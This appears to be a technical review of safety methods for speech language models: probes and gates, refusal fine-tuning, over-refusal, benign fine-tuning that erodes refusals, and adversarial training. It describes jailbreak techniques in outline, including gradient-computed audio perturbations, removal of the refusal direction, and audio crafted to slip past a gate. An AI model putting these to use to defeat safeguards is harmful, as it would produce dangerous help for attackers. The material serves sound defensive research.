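The benchmarks don't show whether the gate responds to harmful content or to unusual audio. The harmful training examples were jailbreaks, many of them with unusual audio, while the harmless ones were plain synthesized requests. A gate that reacted to anything other than one clear voice would score well on all three benchmarks, even those missing from its training, and XSTest wouldn't reveal the fault because it also uses plain speech. Harmless dialogues and noisy everyday recordings, such as a driver's request while children argue in the back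 seat, would be a better test.

### Scoring every token inside the model

AEGIS computes its score once, at the end of the request. *PGuard*, from Alibaba, describes a probe that keeps scoring while the model generates its answer. The probe only supplies risk scores, which the operator's program can use to block, interrupt or steer the response.

PGuard first combines hidden states from several layers, since the most useful evidence can appear at different depths for different tokens. For the version built on Qwen3.5-9B, these are layers 20, 24 and 28. If hᵢ is the hidden state at one token in layer i, PGuard computes a score sᵢ = w · hᵢ with a learned vector w and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

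weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

If the three scores were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. PGuard computes the weighted sum of the three hidden states and classifies it into 29 categories of harm, each with its own threshold.

The stateless variant does this for each token separately. It still has some context, because each hidden state already depends on the preceding tokens, but PGuard itself keeps no record of them. The two sequence variants do. One keeps running averages of the hidden states,

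mₜ = a hₜ + (1 − a) mₜ₋₁,

at several speeds. With a = 0.095, a token's influence halves about every seven tokens, while a smaller a preserves it for longer. The other variant uses a recurrent unit, a small network that updates a summary vector after each token and learns how much of the old summary to keep.

A token's score comes from the same computation that predicts the next token, so PGuard can score the request before the answer begins and keep scoring while the model generates the answer. In the accuracy tests below, it produced a score every ten tokens, which is about seven words or three seconds of speech.

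The table gives average F1 scores on written requests and responses. The PGuard variants use Qwen3.5-9B, and the two Qwen3Guard models are separate detectors.

| Detector | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard, stateless | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| PGuard, running averages | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| PGuard, recurrent unit | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.834 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3Guard, complete text | 0.814 | 0.866 |

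Keeping running averages over earlier tokens helps only slightly with requests but considerably with responses. It also makes the verdicts steadier. In one test, about 93% of flagged samples had at least 50 consecutive high-risk tokens with the running averages, compared with 60% to 69% without them. Steadiness is useful in a voice assistant because a brief spike in the score could cut off a harmless sentence.

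PGuard slows the model only slightly. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the variant and input length. Across the three model sizes in the speed tests, it increased the time to the first token by at most 3.56%. The same increase would add about 8 milliseconds to the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model's time to the first token, which is 235 milliseconds. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds for each check.

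False alarms are the larger drawback. The Qwen3.5-9B variants flagged under 0.3% of responses in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, but about 5% in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Alibaba treats as harmless. Some of the WildChat flags may be justified. When Alibaba sent flagged responses to a slower reasoning model for review, the share of Alpaca responses blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. The reasoning model would have to review many more responses, and would add more delay, if traffic resembled WildChat.

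Alibaba tested PGuard on text and on images with text, but not on audio. Foo and Lee (2026) give some reason to expect it to work on speech. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, they found a direction in Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless written requests. Removing that direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing a direction found from speech. A probe trained on text might therefore transfer well to speech. But their recordings were clean synthetic readings of written prompts, which are the easiest case for transfer. A probe on the language model's hidden states would also miss harm that a later component adds to the voice.

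### A readable signal may not be the one the model acts on

A probe can find evidence of harm in a layer even if the model doesn't use that evidence when it refuses. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) say of their own probes of text models that good separation at a layer isn't evidence that the layer causes the behavior.

Foo and Lee tested the difference directly in speech models. They made spoken versions of 588 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones to get a direction. They removed that direction from the hidden states and measured how the models' tendency to refuse changed.

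The measure G is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of first tokens typical of refusals and that of first tokens typical of compliant answers. When G = 0, the two groups are equally likely. On harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Omni's average G was 6.85, a ratio of about 940 to 1 in favor of refusal.

Harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at every language-model layer that Foo and Lee tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing the direction at layer 8 lowered G by only 0.10, while removing it at layer 16 lowered G by 7.10, enough to make compliance slightly more likely than refusal. A probe would therefore have been very accurate at both layers, even though refusal depended heavily on the direction only at layer 16.

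The contrast is less clear for two reasons. First, later layers may compensate when only layer 8 is changed. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered G by 6.01, although layer 15 has a large effect on its own. Second, the harmless requests came from templates, so part of the direction may reflect phrasing. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, but it was still far larger than at layer 8 (0.03).

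Even a large change in G didn't reliably change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although G fell by a similar amount in all three.

A detector can work well enough with a signal that only correlates with harm. AEGIS doesn't need the model to act on the signal either, because its adapters force the refusal. But the signal may no longer correlate with harm on unfamiliar requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes of text models were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. The probes had learned superficial patterns, which fail when an attacker words the request differently.

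*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies questions that a recording doesn't contain enough information to answer, warns that a probe may learn only which category a question belongs to. To check for this shortcut, it also measures accuracy within one category. The equivalent here would be to compare harmful questions about car locks with harmless ones, rather than with questions about the weather.

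In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improve probes by adding a short instruction after the user's request that asks the model to classify the request. They take the probe's reading at that instruction, then discard the instruction so that the model's answer doesn't change. This raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on datasets the probe wasn't trained on. Asking the model to sort requests into "malicious" and "benign" worked no better by this measure than asking for "A" and "B", which suggests that the format of the instruction produced most of the gain. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

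### Access and attacks on the gate

A company that rents a speech model can use VoiceSHIELD or SALMONN-Guard without the provider's help. A probe reads the model's hidden states, and AEGIS also changes them, so the company would have to ask the provider to run the probe or install AEGIS. Each new model also needs its own probe. Using PGuard on a new model requires choosing layers and training again, even if the new model belongs to the same family as the old one.

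Someone who downloads the weights of a model with AEGIS attached can delete the gate and the adapters, so AEGIS mainly protects models that a company runs on its own servers. Even then, if the company uses a publicly available speech model, an attacker could train a similar gate on a copy and look for audio that defeats both.

Liao and colleagues didn't test attacks of this kind. The jailbreaks in their benchmarks are designed to get a harmful answer from the speech model, but not to keep g low. An attacker who knew about the gate would try to do both, and if g stayed below the threshold, the adapters would never switch on. The 2.6% unsafe rate therefore describes unfamiliar attacks by people who don't know about AEGIS. PGuard's jailbreak results have the same limitation, since they come from fixed sets of prompts written without PGuard in mind.

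## Fine-tuning speech models to refuse

AEGIS makes a model refuse only when its gate detects risk. Safety fine-tuning changes how the model answers in the first place, so it needs no gate and adds no delay. The basic recipe for a speech model has four steps:

1. Collect harmful written requests and convert them to speech with a synthesizer.
2. Pair each recording with a refusal, such as "I can't help with stealing a car."
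3. Add harmless spoken requests with ordinary answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
4. Train the model to predict each answer, one token at a time.

The last step uses the same next-token loss as ordinary language-model training. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T,

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | request, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

If a refusal starts with "I" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.02, the token adds 3.91 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. Developers often keep the audio encoder fixed and train only the language model, or LoRA adapters attached to it.

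### How much carries over from text

Developers usually build a speech model on a text model that has already learned to refuse. They still need spoken training data to teach refusal because the text model's refusals don't fully carry over to speech.

In OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o, refusals carried over almost completely from text to audio. The model's safety scores were 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, and it refused harmless requests at nearly the same rate in both. An appendix to the system card gives higher safety scores, 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio, without explaining the difference. OpenAI had trained the model on a wide range of voices and found that its refusals didn't vary among them. Poor recordings, background noise and echoes seemed to make it less safe, though the evidence was anecdotal.

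Open models have often done worse. In *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) conclude from earlier research that speech models often accept spoken requests they would refuse in writing and are considerably less safe than the text models they are built on.

Some of the largest figures need careful reading, because a model can fail to refuse a request without answering it. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that switching from text to speech raised the non-refusal rate of SALMONN 7B, an open speech model, by 67.14%, but its rate of unsafe answers by only 4.47%. A likely reason is that the model often didn't answer. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, discarded their speech-only results for SALMONN because it only repeated what it heard. Repeating a request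 isn't a refusal, but it gives the user no harmful help. The emotion study also found that, for Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap in failure rate between the safest and least safe speaker emotions was about as large as the average failure rate.

Some speech models give harmful answers more often when a request is spoken than when it is typed, but others don't. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 12% of typed requests and 47% of the same requests read aloud. Its successor, Qwen2-Audio, gave them to 15% of typed requests and 8% of spoken ones.

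More recent models also refuse plainly harmful speech about as reliably as text. Wang and colleagues gave eight models and variants the same requests in both forms. Without a jailbreak, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests as text and 92.1% as clear speech. Jailbreaks spread over several turns reduced refusals in both forms, to below 15% for most models in text.

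Protection of secrets carried over from text to speech much less well. When asked to repeat, format or save things like account numbers and passwords, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of cases with text and 77.7% with clear speech. Gemini-3-Flash identified 98.0% of the sensitive English recordings when asked about them but disclosed the secret in 88.8%, so the disclosures don't seem to come from a failure to recognize secrets.

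Foo and Lee's experiments help explain why refusals carry over from text to speech. DeSTA2.5 refused 87% of harmful spoken requests. Its language model stayed fixed when its developers added audio, so these refusals must come from text training. It has an easier task than most models because it also receives a written transcript of the speech. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every request, Voxtral refused 60%, and LLaMA-Omni refused almost none.

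### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

OpenAI wrote new voice tests for the GPT-Live models, released in July 2026. It compared the models with those behind ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of spoken prompts. One set came from conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI created the other by generating difficult requests from its safety policies and converting them to speech, which let it cover situations that rarely come up in real traffic.

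On the synthetic prompts, the new models scored at least as high as the old ones in every category. On the real prompts they generally did too, with two small declines. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88, and GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 on sexual content, down from 0.97. Neither decline was statistically significant, but performance may still have dropped. With 200 prompts per model, for example, the margin of error on a drop from 0.88 to 0.82 would be about 0.07.

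The choice of prompts probably favors the new models, because OpenAI built the real-conversation set around cases where the earlier models hadn't responded ideally. A replacement with different weaknesses would tend to look better on those cases even if it were no safer overall. The scores also reflect the text models to which GPT-Live hands difficult requests, so they don't measure the voice model's training alone.

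OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use. Real users make more ambiguous requests, refer back to earlier parts of a long conversation, and sometimes keep pushing after a refusal. The driver, for example, might ask about the locked car five times, with a slightly different story each time.

Red teaming comes closer to that persistence. The testers worked without the system-level safeguards. They first tested the models before any safety training, to establish a baseline, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. Their early findings led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it doesn't say how often the testers still succeeded.

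### Why refusal training causes over-refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal in text models to the training examples. Harmful requests also contain harmless words, and the model can learn to treat those words as reasons to refuse. A model trained to refuse "How do I steal a car?" may become more likely to refuse requests containing "How do I" or "car", as well as "steal".

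The choice of harmless examples can counteract a model's tendency to refuse harmless questions. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) took 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and had GPT-4-Turbo make each one harmless by changing one to three words. A question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. The researchers then converted both versions to speech. Because the two versions share nearly all their words, the model can't use those words to decide whether to refuse.

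They used these mirrored pairs in several fine-tuning recipes, including a new one of their own.

### Reshaping the representation space

The new recipe works on the hidden state at the last position of the request in the model's last layer. The model uses this vector, v, to predict the first token of its answer. The Qwen models usually start refusals with "I", as in "I'm sorry", and the score for that token is w · v, where w is a vector of fixed weights. The aim is to move v toward a refusal for harmful requests and away from a refusal for harmless ones.

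1. Run the original model on each harmful question with an added instruction to refuse, and on each mirrored harmless question without one.
2. Subtract the harmless question's hidden state from the harmful question's, and average the differences over all the pairs. Call the result Δ.
3. Multiply each component of Δ by the matching component of w. Keep the components of Δ with the largest products and set the rest to zero. This gives a safety vector, s.
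4. Give every question a target. If v₀ is its hidden state in the original model, the target is v₀ + s for a harmful question and v₀ − s for a harmless one.
5. Train LoRA adapters so that the model's hidden states move toward these targets.

As an example of step 3, suppose Δ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) and w = (2, −1, −0.5). The products are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.2. Keeping the first two components gives s = (0.5, −0.2, 0), and adding s to a hidden state raises the score for "I" by 1.2. The third component would have lowered the score, and probably reflects some other difference between the questions.

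If θ stands for the model's weights and θ₀ for their original values, training minimizes

L = Σ ‖v − target‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The second term penalizes large changes to the weights, which could damage the model's other abilities. The method needs only questions sorted into harmful and harmless, with no written answers. Training took about 35 minutes on two data-center graphics processors.

### What reshaping achieved

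Yang and colleagues compared reshaping with four ordinary fine-tuning methods. One trained the model on complete answers to 1,400 questions from BeaverTails. Two trained it on only the first token of the answer, with either mirrored or unrelated harmless questions. The last, which they call deep fine-tuning, trained the model to switch to a refusal after up to ten tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio. In the "speech and text" column, the spoken question came with a typed request for detailed steps.

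| Training | Harmful answers, speech and text | Harmful answers, speech only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Complete answers | 19.7% | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| First token, unrelated questions | 1.9% | 0.9% | 16.6% |
| First token, mirrored questions | 2.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| Deep, mirrored questions | 2.5% | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Reshaping, mirrored questions | 5.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

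Training on complete answers, the standard method, tripled the rate of harmful answers to speech-only input. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable data. The answers labeled "safe" may also have been less safe than labeled. Lu and colleagues found so much harmful content in the preferred answers of SafeRLHF, a similar dataset, that they used Llama 2 to write new ones.

Mirrored questions reduced over-refusal compared with unrelated ones, and reshaping reduced it much further. However, with reshaping, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers somewhat more often than with the first-token recipes. Qwen2.5-Omni showed hardly any such trade-off. Reshaping cut its harmful answers to speech alone from 8.6% to 1.7%, about the same as the mirrored first-token recipe, and raised over-refusal from 1.7% to 2.2%, whereas the mirrored recipe raised it to 6.2%. Across three generations of Qwen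 models, reshaping raised over-refusal by an average of 0.88 percentage points.

The penalty on weight changes did much to limit over-refusal. Without it, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.1% of harmless questions. In step 3, Yang and colleagues kept the top 25% of components for Qwen2-Audio, because keeping 51% nearly doubled over-refusal to 3.9% without making the model much safer. They chose 25% after seeing results on the same test, so the Qwen2-Audio figures are probably slightly too favorable.

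The low over-refusal rates also depend on the harmless questions being easy. The untrained Qwen2-Audio refused only 1.3% of them, compared with about 37% of the spoken XSTest requests in Liao and colleagues' study. The effect of reshaping on those harder requests is unclear. The harmful questions that Yang and colleagues tested were also all plainly harmful, with no jailbreaks or perturbations.

Conversation quality barely changed in the newer models. On AIR-Bench, which rates spoken conversation from 0 to 10, Qwen2-Audio's score fell from 6.86 to 6.83 and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 5.59 to 5.53. The score of the oldest model, Qwen-Audio, fell from 6.03 to 5.43.

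### Training on synthetic embeddings

SEA trains on embeddings, the vectors that an encoder would normally compute from a recording, but creates them directly, without any audio.

1. GPT-4o-mini picks out the harmful phrase, expands it into a sentence such as "a man is laundering money", and rewrites the request as "How do I perform this activity?"
2. The audio encoder turns a silent recording into a set of vectors, E.
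3. An optimizer adjusts E while every weight in the model stays fixed. It stops when the model, asked what is in the audio, gives the sentence from step 1 and also describes the speaker in a chosen way, for instance as an angry woman speaking English.
4. The developer trains the model on E and the rewritten request, paired with a refusal.

The optimizer in step 3 minimizes

L(E) = −½ [log p(content answer | E) + log p(style answer | E)].

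The vectors needn't correspond to any sound a person could recognize, as long as the model interprets them as speech about laundering money.

Lu and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless written examples from SafeRLHF. For Qwen2-Audio, optimizing one set of vectors took an average of 12 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, or about ten hours for all 3,000. It succeeded 98.4% of the time. When the researchers reworded the question about the audio, the model still gave the intended content 97.2% of the time.

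They trained on the results in two ways, using either ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the next-token loss or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses a good and a bad answer to the same request and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one, while a comparison with the original model limits how far the new model departs from it. As a control, they trained on the same number of written examples without any audio vectors.

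| Qwen2-Audio, trained with | Typed request | Spoken request | Typed request, spoken phrase | The same after noise | AIR-Bench speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 14.7% | 7.7% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 5.47 |
| Text, SFT | 5.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 16.5% | 5.58 |
| SEA, SFT | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.87 |
| Text, DPO | 6.6% | 4.9% | 18.9% | 35.6% | 5.58 |
| SEA, DPO | 7.7% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.57 |

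The percentages are attack success rates. In the third and fourth columns, the user types a harmless-looking instruction and only the harmful phrase is spoken, in one case after three seconds of white noise. (An appendix swaps the untrained model's figures for these two columns, but the average is the same either way.)

Training on text alone worked fairly well when the whole request was spoken. SEA's large advantage was on requests split between text and audio, the same format as its training examples. The result shows that the model learned to combine the two parts, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles attacks in other formats.

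Lu and colleagues also did not test directly for over-refusal, so the model may have become too cautious. A model that refused every typed request about "this activity" in a recording would do very well on the split requests. The AIR-Bench scores are only indirect evidence. They fell noticeably with SFT but not with DPO, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend DPO.

Synthesizing speech is an easier alternative to SEA. Yang and colleagues produced their training data with an ordinary synthesizer, but Lu and colleagues didn't compare SEA with synthesized speech. SEA makes more sense for inputs that are hard to generate, such as the brain recordings Lu and colleagues mention as a possible future use.

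### How harmless fine-tuning undoes safety

Fine-tuning a speech model after its release can make it stop refusing harmful requests, even if the data is harmless and nobody is trying to weaken the model. This could happen, for example, when a breakdown service downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on thousands of ordinary questions from drivers.

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied this situation with Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA adapters in the language models. Their main training set was SD-QA, which contains about 6,000 spoken factual questions.

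They suspected that harmless recordings would do more damage if a model represented them much as it represents harmful ones. To test this, they converted each recording into a vector e and found its distance to the nearest harmful request:

d(i) = minⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where i is a harmless recording and j runs over the harmful ones. They then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the recordings. In one version the vectors came from the model's own encoder. In others they came from separate networks that captured mainly the words, mainly the sound, or both.

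The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 520 spoken requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, after training on a quarter of SD-QA.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest, model's own encoder | Closest in words | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 58.1% | 87.1% | 34.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 2.9% |
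| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 30.1% | 9.4% | 23.5% |

Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the danger. By one measure, the recording closest to a request for help hacking a corporate network was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed. Exam questions with one-letter answers, from the MMSU dataset, did nearly as much damage. After training on the quarter of those questions closest to harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.62% to 71.15%.

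The AdvBench figures may exaggerate the danger. On SafetyBench, a broader set of 939 harmful prompts, the same MMSU training raised Kimi-Audio's rate only from 14.2% to 15.3%, and the SD-QA training behind the 87.1% figure raised it to 26.3%. The results were also erratic. Training on a random 25%, 50% and 75% of SD-QA gave AdvBench rates of 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7%, and adding café noise to the most damaging recordings lowered Kimi-Audio's rate from 87.1% to 1.0%. No single figure reliably predicts the effect on a particular product, but the overall risk looks real because even randomly chosen data usually made the models less safe.

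General decline doesn't explain it. On a set of reasoning problems, Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose slightly.

### Recognition without refusal

Roh and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. They measured how strongly hidden states pointed in a direction associated with refusal. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, this measure fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the quarter of SD-QA closest in wording, and to 8 after training on three quarters. The encoder was fixed, so it produced the same vectors for each recording as it had before fine-tuning.

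This would be the same gap between risk and refusal that Liao and colleagues found in successful jailbreaks. However, a fixed encoder shows only that the language model receives the same information, and the model may no longer classify a request as harmful. Probing for harmfulness before and after fine-tuning would test this more directly. The refusal signal is also an imperfect predictor of harmful answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after training on audio and to 42 after training on transcripts of the same questions, yet training on transcripts led to more harmful answers (16.4% against 9.4%). The refusal direction is also unreliable in that model, because the researchers computed it by comparing 519 refusals with a single harmful answer.

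Training on transcripts had the opposite effect in Audio Flamingo 3, lowering the rate of harmful answers to 2.1%. Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each model feeds audio into its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its encoder's output into a region far from ordinary text, where the refusals learned from text may be weak and easy to disturb. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output on nearly unchanged, so audio and text overlap more and training on either one disturbs the same refusals. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be established from three models that differ in many other ways.

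The same mechanism could explain why early open models became less safe when their developers added audio, since that step is also fine-tuning on mostly harmless data.

### Keeping the refusals

One remedy is to choose training data far from harmful requests. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the recordings whose words were farthest from such requests, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to less than 4% of AdvBench, a lower rate than before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Omni still gave more harmful answers than before, but some of its published figures are identical to those for random selection, which may be a copying error.

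Training on data that includes step-by-step reasoning was also safer. In the two models tested, neither model's rate of harmful answers to AdvBench rose by more than about one percentage point. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni started to comply with a request and then corrected itself while reasoning.

The simplest remedy required no retraining. Roh and colleagues added a system prompt, a written instruction given to the model before the conversation, to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. This cut the share of AdvBench requests that one Kimi-Audio model answered harmfully from 65.6% to zero. For the other two models, the share fell from 24.4% and 30.1% to under 1%, though both still answered about 6% of SafetyBench requests harmfully. The researchers didn't report this test for the Kimi-Audio model that had reached 87.1%.

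These tests didn't measure over-refusal. In AOR-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that safety prompts generally made models refuse harmless speech significantly more often. If the breakdown service restores its assistant's refusals, the assistant might also refuse to tell stranded drivers how to get into their own cars.

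## Adversarial training on perturbed speech

The fine-tuning in the last section teaches a model to refuse harmful requests that are spoken normally, but a perturbation to the audio can get around that training. For example, a thief with a copy of the model's weights could record the question "How do I steal a car?" and compute a faint hiss that, when added to the recording, makes the model answer.

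Adversarial training runs this attack and teaches the model to refuse the altered recording. The old hiss may then stop working, so the training program computes a new one the next time it reaches that recording.

### Two linked problems

Each round solves an inner problem and then an outer one. Let x be the recording of a harmful request, δ the perturbation, f_θ the model with weights θ, and L(f_θ(x), y) the next-token loss for an answer y. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that makes a compliant opening, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", as likely as possible:

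δ* = argmin_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y_comply).

The outer problem is to change the weights so that the same audio gets a refusal:

min_θ L(f_θ(x + δ*), y_refuse), averaged over the harmful requests.

The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how each value in the recording affects the loss, moves every value up or down by a fixed step α to lower the loss, and repeats. If the perturbation exceeds a set limit, PGD shrinks it back to that limit.

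The model learns more from perturbed recordings than from clean ones. Suppose it gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.95 on the clean recording. The loss for that token is only 0.05, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. If the perturbation lowers the probability to 0.10, the loss rises to 2.30, and the next update changes the weights much more.

The classical form of adversarial training, which researchers developed for tasks such as image classification, uses one loss for both steps. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it as

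min_θ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), averaged over the training data,

where y is the correct answer. The attack raises the same loss that training lowers. A low loss at the end therefore means that the model gives the correct answer even under the worst perturbation the attack could find.

Training on the perturbation that makes a refusal least likely works less well for a language model, which can fail to refuse in many ways. That perturbation might only make the model produce nonsense. Choosing perturbations that push the model toward a compliant answer concentrates the training on harmful ones. The disadvantage is that a low final loss no longer reflects the worst case. It shows that the model refuses when a perturbation pushes it toward "Sure", but a perturbation aimed at another opening might still succeed.

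As in safety fine-tuning, developers also mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers.

### Added noise, an earlier defense

*SpeechGuard*, a 2024 paper from Amazon, describes adversarial training as impractical for language models because it requires too much computation. The paper instead tests a defense that requires much less, which adds random noise to the audio before the model receives it.

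The researchers first tested the attack on four of their own speech models, using 360 recordings of fifteen people reading 180 harmful questions aloud. The perturbations succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had handled safely before. On average, they were at least 60 decibels below the speech, with at most a millionth of its energy. Random noise at a similar level worked less than 6% of the time, so the attack's success depends almost entirely on the exact shape of the perturbation.

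Added noise disrupts that shape, but a speech encoder can usually tolerate the noise. Noise 60 decibels below the speech reduced the attack success rate from 90–94% to 3–8%, depending on the model. At 24 decibels below the speech, the loudest noise tested, the rate was at most 2.5%.

The noise also made the models less useful. The best model gave helpful answers to 81 of 100 harmless questions without noise, 73 with the faintest noise and 69 with noise at 30 decibels. *SpeechGuard* describes the effect as insignificant, but the loss at 30 decibels, about one in seven helpful answers, would disappoint users of a product.

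An attacker who knows about the defensive noise can also plan for it. In *SpeechGuard*'s tests, such attacks on one model succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% without the defense. The perturbations had to be far stronger, at only 10 decibels below the speech, which is a tenth of the speech's energy and about 25 times the energy of the defensive noise. *SpeechGuard* treats their audibility as an advantage of the defense. Audibility would help if the attacker had to hide the perturbation from someone, for example in a video that plays near the victim's phone. It wouldn't help against a thief who is alone with an assistant and doesn't mind how the recording sounds. The attacks also stopped after 100 steps, and a patient attacker could take more.

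*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) proposes smoothing a full-duplex model's internal representations instead of its audio.

### How Alexos and colleagues trained their models

Adding noise does not remove the model's weakness. A year later, several of the same Amazon researchers worked with Alexos and colleagues to try to remove that weakness through adversarial training. They describe their work as the first to successfully adapt the technique to defend speech models against jailbreaks.

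Their models have the usual three parts. A 24-layer conformer, a type of network common in speech recognition, encodes the audio. Two small convolutional blocks shorten the sequence, and a FLAN-T5 language model with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters writes the answer as text. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned speech recognition from LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of read English, in 26 epochs (passes through the data).
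2. It learned to answer spoken questions from 160,000 harmless examples, or 150 hours of synthetic speech, in 200 epochs. This produced the base model.
3. For 100 more epochs, the researchers alternated between harmful and harmless speech. In one epoch, they attacked each of 6,600 harmful recordings and trained the model to refuse the perturbed version. In the next, they trained it on ordinary answers to harmless questions, without any attack.

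The harmful recordings total only four hours. Alexos and colleagues took the questions and refusals from four public text collections and used two speech synthesizers to read each question in 2 to 26 voices. The attack ran for 30 steps on the small model and 50 on the large one. They left out PGD's size limit because, they report, the perturbations were barely audible without it. In the third stage, they trained only LoRA adapters, using eight 24 GB GPUs.

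(The objective printed in the paper contains only the loss for the compliant answer. The algorithm printed beside it trains on the refusal, as in the formulas above.)

For comparison, they gave the same base models 100 epochs of ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same harmful recordings, without perturbations.

### Results under attack

The test used 66 synthetic harmful questions kept out of training. The table gives the large model's safety rates after 50 attack steps of different sizes.

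| Attack step size | Base model | Safety fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.1% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.00005 | 41.5% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 28.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

Safety fine-tuning looks almost perfect when no one attacks the model, but it loses half of its protection under the strongest attack. Adversarial training keeps more than two-thirds of its protection under that attack. It also did better than safety fine-tuning at every step size, which is more convincing than a better result at any single one.

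The small model was much weaker. Under the strongest attack, its safety rate was 4.5% with no safety training, 7.6% with safety fine-tuning and 33.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training was a large relative improvement, but the attack still got unsafe answers to two-thirds of the questions. Alexos and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to learn from perturbed speech.

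For the large model, the average number of steps a successful attack needed rose only from 17 after safety fine-tuning to 19 after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore stopped more attacks but hardly slowed the ones that worked. Longer attacks lowered every model's safety rate, though for most models the decline leveled off by 100 steps.

### The effect of harmless speech

Alexos and colleagues repeated adversarial training with smaller amounts of harmless speech. The safety rates below are for the strongest attack.

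| Training | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 25 hours of harmless speech | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| Adversarial, 50 hours | 60.6% | 33.3% |
| Adversarial, 150 hours | 71.2% | 19.7% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 48.5% | 7.6% |

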